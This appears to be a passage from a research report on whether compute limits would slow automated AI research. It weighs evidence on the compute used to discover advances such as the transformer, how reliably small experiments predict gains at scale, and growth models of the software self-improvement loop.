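Best-of-N models suit ideas that compete for the same role. A language model built on a transformer doesn't also need an LSTM, so only the better design counts. But many improvements can work together, such as a new optimiser and a new way of encoding token positions. If the gains from all useful ideas combined fully and the supply of ideas didn't run out, 100 times as many tests would give 100 times as many doublings, compared with 3.3 extra doublings in the α = 2 case. The overlap in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggests that real improvements fall between these extremes. The more their gains combine, the less the pace of progress depends on the frequency of advances as large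 as the transformer.

These models also assume that the distribution stays the same as the search goes on. Forethought describes a world in which it changes, because each level of compute opens a new pool of ideas that would have done little at smaller scales. Researchers gradually explore each pool once they have enough compute for runs of that size. In that world, past growth in compute kept opening new pools, but a company with fixed compute would have only its current one. Its progress would depend on how rich that pool was and how much of it people had already searched. The size of earlier pools is not much of a guide to that progress.

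In every version, N is the number of ideas that somebody has *tested*. Suppose automation lets a company propose 100 times as many ideas, but its chips allow only four times as many tests. If it chooses which ideas to test at random, the best gain improves by 2× with α = 2 and by 1.4× with α = 4. Testing every proposal would improve it by 10× and 3.2×. A researcher who could tell from theory or a tiny experiment which 4% of the proposals were the most promising would get nearly the benefit of testing all of them, and AI systems might become very good at this. Without that skill, the other 96% of the proposals are of no use until the company has enough chips to test them.

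## How much compute it takes to find an advance

A company with a fixed stock of chips can test fewer ideas if each test takes more compute. Josephson holds that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and also helped most at large scale. If he is right, extra automated researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips.

In a comment on Josephson's essay, Ryan Greenblatt called this claim false. He wrote that researchers had found the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention with training runs of around 10¹⁹ FLOP, about seven orders of magnitude below the frontier runs of 2025. He doesn't deny that some gains grow with compute.

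### The scale of the original experiments

The original papers contain enough detail to check this. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, reports its training compute directly. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini et al., 2017) gives the training time, number of chips and measured speed for several mixture-of-experts models. *Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019) gives model sizes and amounts of text for multi-query attention, from which the compute can be calculated.

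| Model | Hardware and time | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, base | 8 P100s, 12 hours | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 8 P100s, 3.5 days | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Mixture of experts, smallest language model | 16 K40s, 15 hours | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Mixture of experts, high-budget language model | 32 K40s, 47 hours | 8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Mixture of experts, translation between many languages | 64 K40s, 12 days | up to 2.5 × 10²⁰ |
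| Multi-query attention, translation | 32 TPUv3 cores, 2 hours | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Multi-query attention, language model | 32 TPUv3 cores, 3 hours | 1 × 10¹⁹ |

Greenblatt's figure is about right for most of these runs, but not for the multilingual translation model, though the estimate of 2.5 × 10²⁰ for that model assumes a chip speed more than twice the highest that Shazeer and colleagues reported for their language models.

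Greenblatt also equates 10¹⁹ FLOP with about an hour on one H100, which is too low. The run would take about seven hours at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and nearly three even at the chip's rated maximum of about 10¹⁵. Even seven hours on one H100 is trivial for an AI company, so the error doesn't affect his argument.

The smallest mixture-of-experts model is the hardest result to reconcile with Josephson's view. It slightly outperformed the best published LSTM trained for the same number of passes through the data, which had used about 12 times as much compute. A gain of that size therefore appeared in a run of less than 10¹⁸ FLOP. However, the new model needed far more memory, with 4.3 billion parameters to the LSTM's 151 million.

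Multi-query attention needed even less compute to find, because a calculation predicts its main benefit. A transformer that generates text has to reload the stored keys and values for every new token. Shazeer showed that the ratio of memory traffic to arithmetic is roughly

n/d + 1/b

where n is the length of the text, d the width of the model and b the number of texts it generates at once. If all h heads share one set of keys and values, the first term falls to n/(dh). Experiments still had to show whether sharing made the model worse. It did so only slightly: perplexity, a measure of prediction error derived from the loss, rose from 29.9 to 30.2 in the language model.

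"Attention Is All You Need," which introduced the transformer, reports 18 variants of the base model in addition to its final runs. Together, these runs used roughly 10²⁰ FLOP by the paper's own method of counting. But Greenblatt guesses that researchers first found each of the three advances with 5 to 100 times less compute than the final runs used. He thinks the larger runs helped to verify the advances but may not have been essential.

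A more serious objection is that 10¹⁹ FLOP was a lot of compute for a language model in 2017. The big transformer used as much as the single GNMT model did for English to German, and the most compute-intensive ensemble in *Attention Is All You Need* used only about 50 times more. So the transformer's inventors were working close to the frontier of their field, and their success doesn't show that anyone could find the next transformer with a ten-millionth of today's frontier compute. Multi-query attention is better evidence for that claim, because by 2019 OpenAI had trained GPT-2 with roughly 200 times the compute of Shazeer's language model.

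Mixture of experts has a longer history, which gives each side some support. Researchers proposed the idea in 1991, and by 2013 others had built it into the layers of a deep network. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated the large improvements expected in theory. They blamed this partly on chips that handled branching badly and partly on small datasets. When they trained on about a billion words, adding experts brought little benefit beyond a billion parameters. With 100 billion words, the model kept improving up to 68 billion parameters. The idea took almost no compute to find, but it became valuable only 26 years later, when the necessary data, hardware and engineering were available. Even so, training each model in the 100-billion-word experiment probably took only around 10¹⁹ FLOP, because the network did so little computation per word.

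Noam Shazeer wrote or co-wrote all three papers, which may mean that skill at choosing ideas was scarcer than compute, although he also worked at Google, which had plenty of both. As Greenblatt acknowledges, the three advances are a biased sample, since researchers probably find large improvements earlier and at smaller scale than typical ones.

### Barnett's catalogue

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) studies a broader sample. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, wanted to know whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by restricting compute. He started with Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, whose developers had published extensive details of their training, and traced their methods back through LLaMA 1, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V2. He identified 36 pre-training innovations that developers had used, including tokenisers, optimisers, scaling laws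 and ways of spreading a training run over thousands of chips.

For each innovation, Barnett estimated development compute and hardware capacity from the paper that introduced it. Development compute is the total FLOP for every model trained in the paper, including variants. Hardware capacity is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each. Some papers gave too little information, and he got some of the compute figures from their authors.

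| Innovation | Year | Development compute (FLOP) | Hardware (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| ZeRO, which divides a model's training state among chips | 2019 | negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | not known |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2,200 |
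| DeepSeekMoE, a mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | not known |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | not known |

Nine of the 36 advances took negligible compute to develop. Eight of these change only how the hardware carries out a calculation, so researchers can test them with a few training steps, though often on a large cluster.

Among the other 27, development compute grew 2.53× a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38) and hardware capacity grew 2.14× a year (1.44 to 2.76). Barnett summarises this in the abstract as a yearly doubling. Cheaper chips explain only part of the growth, since performance per dollar improved by about 1.3× a year. But training compute for notable models grew faster, by about 4.1× a year, so the typical innovation used a shrinking fraction of the compute in a leading training run. This is evidence against the strongest version of Josephson's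 claim, that the compute used in experiments would have to grow as fast as the compute used in frontier runs.

Barnett then found that limiting development compute to the amount used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would limiting hardware to 8 H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls were unlikely to slow it in rival countries. Josephson, by contrast, expects export controls to slow progress by making major compute-dependent advances harder to find and check.

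Each cap allows about half of the catalogue, but not the same innovations. If GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a common estimate, then 21 of the 36 innovations fit under the first cap. Those 21 include the nine that took negligible development compute, but researchers developed at least five of the nine on large clusters, so the 8-H100 cap would rule them out. Only about 14 fit under both caps.

The hardware result is also based on incomplete data. Barnett gives a hardware figure for only 23 innovations, 14 of which fit under the cap. Of the 13 innovations without a figure, nine took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, which would take 8 H100s at least seven months. Their developers almost certainly used more chips than that, so probably at most half of the 36 innovations fit under the cap.

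Age makes an even bigger difference. Under the GPT-2 cap, the catalogue divides like this:

| Year of innovation | Number in catalogue | Number under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 or earlier | 22 | 17 |
| 2023 | 6 | 4 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

So "half" is an average over a decade in which experiments grew enormously, which makes it a poor guide to what researchers could find under the same cap today. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation that takes non-negligible compute to develop will need about 10²⁴ FLOP, and that the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. He thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, though they would still be 10 to 100 times below the resources used for frontier models in 2025.

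These figures measure the compute researchers used, which may be far more than they needed. A team with a thousand chips has little reason to find out whether ten would be enough. Barnett expects that with less compute, researchers would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier.

A cap on the size of training runs might also reduce the value of an advance without preventing its discovery. If an advance gives a 10× gain in the largest permitted run and a 100× gain in a larger one, researchers could find it but would get only the 10× gain. Forethought therefore argues that a cap would hold back AI capabilities more effectively than people assume when they expect better algorithms to cut the compute required by 3× every year.

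### What the catalogue leaves out

All the published experiments in the catalogue used about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. That is less than a twentieth of the compute used in the final training run of Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models that benefited from them. If this were all the compute that research required, a leading company would have far more than it needed to find new methods.

But papers mainly report the experiments that worked. Barnett leaves out the compute used on failed ideas and preliminary tests, and suggests interviewing researchers to find out how much there was. It could be a lot, since Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

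Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and uses them all for experiments. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the company could complete about 1,250 projects of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. If one project in a hundred succeeds, it would find about a dozen advances. Additional researchers couldn't run more projects of this size because the chips are already busy, but they could raise the success rate or find ways to make each project smaller. If they learned to test each idea with 10²² FLOP, the company could test 100 times as many ideas.

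The catalogue also gives every innovation equal weight, regardless of how much it improved models or saved resources. Barnett proposes adding compute-equivalent gains in future work. Estimates by Gundlach and colleagues give a rough idea of what that might show. The researchers attribute 72% of the progress they measured to the transformer, whose development used much less compute than the GPT-2 cap allows. They attribute another 16% to the Chinchilla split between model size and data, whose development took about 50 times more compute than the cap allows. Weighted by gain, then, most past progress came from an advance that took little compute to find. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because it rests almost entirely on the transformer.

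Third, Barnett omits later refinements, counting only the paper that introduced each innovation. Developers often adopt a revised version, which can take more compute to develop than the original. For example, multi-query attention shares keys and values across all heads. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) proposes sharing them within small groups of heads instead. This grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses, is almost as fast as multi-query attention, and its quality is close to that of ordinary attention. Developing grouped-query attention took about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, perhaps 20 times as much as all the models in Shazeer's 2019 paper on multi-query attention.

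Greenblatt accepts that the modern forms of these advances probably came from larger experiments. He doubts that the extra compute was always necessary, and strongly suspects that small experiments, plus a calculation of memory use, would have been enough to find grouped-query attention. Even where a refinement did need large runs, nobody has measured how much it added to the original gain.

The catalogue also excludes unpublished methods from closed companies and everything developed for the stages after pre-training. It therefore omits reinforcement learning for reasoning, perhaps the largest recent advance.

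### How small is a small experiment?

As Josephson pointed out, leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. A hundred H100s running for a week can perform about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, over 2,000 times the 10¹⁹ in Greenblatt's examples. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 in Barnett's catalogue would each have taken such a cluster about three to sixteen weeks. So Josephson is right about how researchers work now, but the amount of compute they use doesn't establish how much they need.

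Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, argued that near-frontier experiments aren't essential to progress. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer experiments close to frontier size than it could ten years ago. If progress depended on such experiments, it should have slowed, but Davidson sees no sign that it has.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, the number of near-frontier experiments can fall worldwide without falling at any leading company. A company that spends half as much on experiments as on its final run can afford 500 experiments at a thousandth of the final run's size, whether that run costs $1 million or $100 million. As long as its budget keeps growing, it can keep running that many. A company with fixed compute could also keep running experiments of the same absolute size, but it couldn't move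 on to larger ones.

Second, the transformer's growing advantage could have kept measured software progress steady even as new advances became rarer. A growing number of researchers could also have made up for a shortage of large experiments. Davidson's argument does make it unlikely that progress depends strictly on the worldwide number of near-frontier experiments, but it doesn't show whether progress would continue at the same pace if companies' experiments stopped growing.

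### How much a compute cut would slow research

Despite his disagreement with Josephson, Greenblatt agrees that research would be substantially slower with less compute. He estimated how much slower it would be if a company lost four-fifths of its compute and kept the same human researchers. He assumed a Cobb–Douglas relationship, in which the pace of research is a product of labour and compute, each raised to a fixed power. An exponent of 0.5 on compute gives a slowdown of 5^0.5, or about 2.2 times. The exponent he derived from a survey for *AI 2027* is 0.43, which gives

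5^0.43 ≈ 2.0

so he settled on a slowdown of about two times.

The loss would be greater if AI systems did all the research, because they run on the same chips as the experiments. With a fifth of the compute, the company could run only a fifth as many AI researchers at once, though each would be as fast and as capable as before. Greenblatt assumes that losing parallel researchers does less damage than slowing every researcher down by the same factor, so he gives their number an exponent of only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Adding the 0.5 for experiments gives

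5^(0.25 + 0.5) = 5^0.75 ≈ 3.3

The survey numbers give almost the same total, with 0.43 for experiments and 0.32 for parallel researchers. Greenblatt rounded the answer up to 3.5, partly because he expects experiment compute to matter more once AI does all the research, and partly because less compute might also make each AI researcher somewhat slower or less capable.

These exponents are guesses about modest changes from current conditions, and a formula of this kind assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for scarce compute (*The self-improvement loop when compute is fixed*). Still, they suggest that automation would make research more sensitive to compute. That sensitivity would also help a company whose algorithms improved. If a new method halved the compute needed both to run an AI researcher and to run each experiment, the effect would be the same as doubling the company's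 chips. With an exponent of 0.75, research would then go about 1.7 times faster.

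## Whether small experiments predict gains at large scale

An idea from a small experiment is useful to a company only if researchers can tell whether it will also work in a large training run. No company can afford to repeat its largest run with and without every new method, so researchers compare methods on small models and extrapolate. If the extrapolations are reliable, a company with a fixed stock of chips can check many ideas a year, including those whose gains grow with compute; otherwise, every promising idea needs its own large run.

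### How to check a method with little compute

A careful check has five steps:

1. Train small models of several sizes with the old method, and do the same with the new one.
2. Tune each method separately at each size. This means trying out different hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate.
3. Fit a scaling law to the best results of each method.
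4. Extend both curves to the compute of the planned run and compare them.
5. Train both methods at an intermediate size, well above any used for the fit, and see whether the results lie on the curves.

In an invented example, the old method's reducible loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.070) and the new method's in proportion to C^(−0.080):

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss, old method | Reducible loss, new method | CEG of the new method |
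|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.622 | 1.738 | 0.42 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.380 | 1.445 | 0.56 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.175 | 1.202 | 0.75 |
| 10²⁵ (extrapolated) | 0.525 | 0.479 | 3.2 |

The new method performs worse in all three small comparisons, but the gap shrinks each time. The curves cross at 10²¹ FLOP, and at 10²⁵ FLOP the new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.2. The six small runs together use about 1/45,000 of the large run's compute, or less than 1/2,000 even if tuning multiplies their total by 20.

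Now suppose the researcher makes a small mistake in tuning the new method at 10²⁰ FLOP and gets a reducible loss of 1.242 instead of 1.202. If the unavoidable loss is 1.7, her total loss is 2.94 instead of 2.90, an error of 1.4%. The fitted exponent drops from 0.080 to 0.073 and the predicted CEG at 10²⁵ FLOP drops from 3.2 to about 0.8, so she would reject a method that could have saved two-thirds of the compute.

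The fifth step could reveal her error. In a well-tuned run of 10²² FLOP, the new method would reach a reducible loss of 0.832, beating the old method's 0.851, whereas her faulty curve predicts 0.883 for the new method. That run uses a thousandth of the large run's compute, but 100 times as much as her largest earlier run.

Real comparisons are fragile for the same reason. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that the exponent relating loss to compute may be as low as 0.05, in which case a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in estimated compute.

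### Successful forecasts

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known success. Shortly after the GPT-4 run started, and without using any of its results, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code that wasn't in the training data. It did this by fitting a scaling law to models trained with the same methods and up to 10,000 times less compute. OpenAI says the prediction was highly accurate, and that it could also predict "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute.

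*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek also accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with 1,000 times less compute.

Greenblatt cites the GPT-4 forecast as proof that researchers can extrapolate many advances from much smaller runs. The forecast is good evidence that loss follows a smooth curve when the method stays the same. But choosing between two methods requires two forecasts, and the difference between them may be small. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 1% error in the loss predicted by one forecast leads to an error of about 20% in estimated compute, which is enough to hide a 1.2× advance.

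The forecasts also depend on good hyperparameters for a model too large to tune directly. The best learning rate ordinarily changes as a model gets wider (uses more numbers to represent each token), so a setting that suits a small model can make a large one unstable. Researchers have partly solved this problem with the maximal update parameterisation, or µP, a set of rules for adjusting the learning rate and the model's initial values to its width. The rules are meant to make each training step change the output of every layer by about the same amount at any width. With the common optimiser Adam, for example, the learning rate in most layers should be inversely proportional to the width, so quadrupling the width quarters the rate. Qiu and colleagues report that with µP, settings tuned on a small model have worked in models orders of magnitude larger.

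### What went wrong with Kaplan's scaling law

The most consequential known failure is the 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, which led developers to make models too large and train them on too little text. Kaplan's group wanted to know how the best model size grows with compute, and fitted a law of the form

best model size ∝ Cᵃ

Their data gave an exponent a of 0.88, which they lowered to 0.73 to allow for their choice of batch size (the amount of text the model processes in each training step). Hoffmann and colleagues later found about 0.5. With 10,000 times more compute, an exponent of 0.73 means making the model about 830 times larger and training it on only 12 times more text, while an exponent of 0.5 means increasing both 100 times.

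Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the original result and then removed its flaws one by one, using more than 900 training runs. On a dataset similar to Kaplan's, the exponent changed like this:

| Experiment | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's setup | 0.86 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.70 |
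| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match the decay of the learning rate to the length of the run | 0.57 |
| Drop the decay, and instead tune the batch size and optimiser settings for each model size | 0.52 |

Kaplan's group left the last layer out of their compute estimates. This layer makes up a larger share of smaller models, so the undercount ranged from roughly 10% in the larger models to 90% in the smallest.

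The warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises gradually to its full value. In Kaplan's experiments, it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than some of the small models should have trained in total. These models had to process extra text to finish it, so the best amount of training text looked too high at small scale and seemed to grow too slowly with compute.

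The fixed batch size also hurt small models. At about half a million tokens per batch, optimally sized small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Correcting the learning rate decay, which Hoffmann's group had suspected was the cause, made little difference.

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the later diagnoses in much the same way, citing Porian's group and a 2024 paper by Pearce and Song. The causes they list are the small size of Kaplan's models, the failure to count embedding parameters (the numbers in the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers) and the constant warm-up.

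These flaws changed the slope of the fitted line because they affected small models more than large ones. Porian and colleagues found that a shorter warm-up and better tuning lowered the loss substantially at small scale but only marginally at larger scale. The quality of the fit did not reveal the problem, since the flawed power law explained 99.8% of the variation in the reproduction's data.

Still, small runs can provide enough information to estimate the exponent. The corrected experiments used at most about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, roughly 23,000 times less than Chinchilla, yet they gave almost the same exponent as Hoffmann's much larger study. Better small experiments could probably have avoided the mistake in 2020. But Porian and colleagues already knew which answer the large runs supported, and nobody in 2020 had that knowledge to help them work out which details of the setup mattered.

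### A dispute over optimisers

Kaplan's law concerned how to divide compute, but similar problems come up when researchers compare two training methods. AdamW has been the standard optimiser for language models for years. It adjusts each parameter separately, while newer optimisers such as Muon treat a layer's parameters as a matrix and calculate the adjustments together. Their inventors often claimed that the newer optimisers trained models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW.

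*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives in models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It found that many earlier studies had compared the new optimisers with a badly tuned AdamW. In a model of 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast.

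To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. They did this for every optimiser in six combinations of model size and amount of data. In six more combinations, they tuned only the hyperparameters whose best values seemed to depend on scale. Then they fitted curves to the results to predict good settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter model. As a check, they ran a full search for AdamW at that size, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

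The largest speedup over AdamW fell from 1.4× in the smallest models to about 1.1× in the largest. Extrapolating from 16 runs, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. On this evidence, Muon beats AdamW in small experiments but would lose to it at large scale, the reverse of the new method in the invented example.

Qiu and colleagues got a different result a few months later. They worked out how each optimiser's learning rate should change with model size, and reduced weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters from growing too large) in proportion to width. With these rules, Muon and two similar optimisers were about 1.4 times faster than AdamW at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, the advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew.

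So the same optimiser can appear compute-independent or harmful at scale, depending on how researchers set its learning rate. Qiu and colleagues think poor hyperparameters are the main reason studies disagree. This isn't certain, because Wen and colleagues had also tuned carefully, and their 1.1× figure comes from models trained on about eight times more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

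*Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) reports that developers have trained several large models with Muon, including Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. That makes the forecast of failure at 7 billion parameters look doubtful, though outsiders can't tell how AdamW would have done in the same runs.

*Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* also uses small models to predict a problem at larger scale. Muon relies on a fast approximation that breaks down when certain numbers in its calculations, called singular values, get too small. The researchers tracked these values in models of 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters. A hundredfold increase in model size would shrink them by a factor of only about three in most layers, but by up to about 80 in some late layers. At frontier scale, the approximation should fail in those late layers unless developers improve it. If the trend holds, they can do so before starting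 a large run.

A method can also reach a given loss in fewer training steps but take more time to do so. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a study of models that generate images or video, Muon kept its advantage per step from 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters. But each Muon step took longer, so AdamW reached the same loss sooner over much of the training. As with FlashAttention, the relevant measure on a fixed stock of chips is the time a run takes.

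### Choosing among many ideas

An automated lab would need to sort through hundreds or thousands of ideas, and most would probably be useless. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues reimplemented dozens of published changes to the transformer in one codebase and tested them on a model with 223 million parameters. Most gave no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were minor, added parameters or computing time, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase.

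This study tested only one model size, so it didn't test whether small experiments predict large ones, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that they don't. It shows that a published gain often fails to carry over to another team's code and tasks. It also gives some support to small experiments, because the changes that helped included the SwiGLU activation function and RMS normalisation, both now common in much larger models, as well as mixture of experts. But developers may have adopted some of these changes because of this study, so their later popularity isn't an independent test.

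Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer ideas and did include a second model size. They trained 19 modified transformers with 1.2 billion parameters and compared their average scores on 12 benchmarks with an unmodified model's. Six scored better by more than the usual variation between runs, seven were indistinguishable from the baseline, and six were worse. Only two of the improvements remained significant after a statistical correction for the number of modifications tested.

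Zhao and colleagues then trained 12 of the modified designs with 3 billion parameters. Three became unstable and failed, including one of the two significant improvements, which failed in all three attempts. Of the nine that finished, seven beat the baseline and two lost to it, just as they had at the smaller size. But the order of the seven winners changed a lot, and the best design at the larger size had ranked only seventh at the smaller one.

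This suggests that small runs are better at eliminating bad ideas than at picking the best of several good ones. The evidence is limited because the larger runs used only about 2.5 times as much compute, most designs had a single run at each size, and with only seven designs the reshuffling could easily be chance. Every design also used the same hyperparameters. Better settings might have prevented the three failures, just as they seem to have preserved Muon's advantage.

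Testing many ideas also produces some apparent improvements by chance. If all 19 designs had been useless, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would have been about 62%. With 1,000 useless ideas, about 25 would look like significant improvements. Repeating those 25 tests would remove most of the false positives without a larger model, but it wouldn't show which real improvements fail at scale.

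Small runs have a similar record with training data. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports more than 20,000 runs testing whether small models rank datasets in the same order as larger ones. With standard learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Training the small models with tiny learning rates, which developers wouldn't normally use in a real run, improved the correlation. As in the dispute over Muon, the accuracy of the predictions depended on the small models' setup as well as their size.

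### When loss is the wrong measure

Most of these tests measure pre-training loss, which is convenient because it changes smoothly even in tiny models. But companies want useful models, and two models with similar losses can differ a lot in what they can do.

In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, sigmoid attention is the clearest case of a small increase in loss accompanying a large drop in benchmark scores. Sigmoid attention scores each earlier token separately instead of making the attention weights add up to 1. Its loss was 2.4% higher than the baseline's, but its average benchmark score was 16 percentage points lower. Another change to attention raised the loss by 3.0% and lowered the score by 6 points. A researcher who judged the designs by loss would have thought both were almost as good as the baseline.

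Muon may have a subtler problem of this kind. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared models after fine-tuning, a further stage of training for particular uses. Muon did better when the models had seen little text in pre-training, but AdamW overtook it when they had seen enough. AdamW caught up with less text per parameter in larger models. An experiment with a small model and little data could therefore favour the optimiser that does worse in the finished product, even if the forecast of loss was perfect.

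Reinforcement learning is even harder to test with little compute. In pre-training, every token gives information about the model's quality, and averaging over millions of tokens removes most of the noise. But when a model practises on tasks, each attempt may give only a success or a failure. Reliably telling a 52% success rate from a 50% one takes at least about 4,800 attempts with each model. If every attempt involves hours of programming work, the evaluation alone takes a lot of compute.

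A small model may also fail too often to give any useful signal. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and a new training method eliminates a tenth of the mistakes:

| Model | Success per step, before and after | Success on the whole task, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 99.0% → 99.1% | 37% → 40% |
| Small | 90% → 91% | 1 in 38,000 → 1 in 12,000 |

The small model's success rate triples, but a researcher who ran a few thousand attempts would probably see no successes before or after the change. She could instead measure single steps and calculate the effect on the whole task, but she would have to assume that mistakes are independent and that long tasks need no skills that short ones don't, such as noticing and fixing an earlier mistake. König and colleagues note that smaller models are no use for studying abilities that appear only above a certain size.

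### Greenblatt's question

Greenblatt replies to Josephson that it needn't matter if gains vary with scale, as long as they vary predictably. He concedes that the methods companies use today may be much less predictable than the famous published ones. He thinks the open questions are how predictable gains are, whether researchers can tell in advance which gains will be predictable, and whether enough areas of research are predictable.

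The evidence on pre-training loss mostly favours Greenblatt. Forecasts have worked across a factor of 1,000 or more in compute, and careful small experiments later corrected Kaplan's law. Automated researchers could also do a lot of the tedious work of careful tuning, though every tuning run uses some compute.

It is harder to tell in advance which gains are predictable. König and colleagues argue that small models alone can never establish that a trend continues at larger scale, so larger models must be trained to check. The larger models needn't be full-sized. A company could combine several promising methods in one intermediate-scale training run, and test them separately only if the result fell short of the forecast.

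Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a number, x, to represent the value of extrapolating from small experiments. If researchers can draw accurate conclusions from experiments with a thousandth of a frontier run's compute, x is 1,000, and they can run 1,000 of these experiments with the compute of one frontier-sized experiment. Judging by the published forecasts, x could be in the thousands for pre-training loss. It is probably much lower for reinforcement learning on long tasks, so the average x could fall as AI progress depends more on such training.

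Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, and in their model a fixed x has no effect on whether an intelligence explosion can happen. But x could rise if AI systems became better than people at designing and interpreting small experiments.

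## The self-improvement loop when compute is fixed

With a fixed stock of chips, the software loop speeds up only if better software adds to research faster than further improvements get harder to find. Researchers have used models from growth economics to work out which effect is stronger.

### How the loop works

Eth and Davidson consider a company whose AI systems can do all its research. Better software lets the company run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the same chips. But the researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further doubling of software efficiency takes more work.

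The returns to software research, r, compare these two forces. r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input, meaning all the research done so far, doubles. In the simplest version of the model, research labour is proportional to software efficiency:

- If r is 1, the company must double its total research to double its software. It also has twice the labour it had for the previous doubling, so each doubling takes the same time.
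- If r is 2, it needs only 41% more research in total, and each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before.
- If r is 0.5, it needs four times as much research in total, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

So the loop accelerates when r is above 1 and fades when r is below 1. Forethought's fuller version adds experiment compute, C:

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

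S is software efficiency, L is research labour, which is proportional to S, and R is the combined research input. λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and α is the weight on labour. With compute (C) constant, each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the time needed for the next doubling by 2^(β−λα). r is therefore λα/β.

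The table shows what different values of r would mean if full automation made progress eight times faster at first. It uses Forethought's assumption that software efficiency has recently doubled every three months, leaves out the limits of software, and sets λα at 0.3 for illustration.

| r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for 24 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15% longer | 68 months |
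| 1 | the same | 9 months |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 6 months |
| 2 | 10% shorter | 3.5 months |

A fading loop can still begin with a burst of rapid progress. At the old pace, 24 doublings would take six years. A loop with r = 0.6 finishes them only a few months sooner, but it completes the first eight in five months instead of two years.

### Estimates of r and of the explosion

Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. They conclude that software has probably improved faster, which puts r above 1. Forethought's follow-up uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. Davidson reached the median in steps:

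| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI researchers more capable | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after pre-training | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

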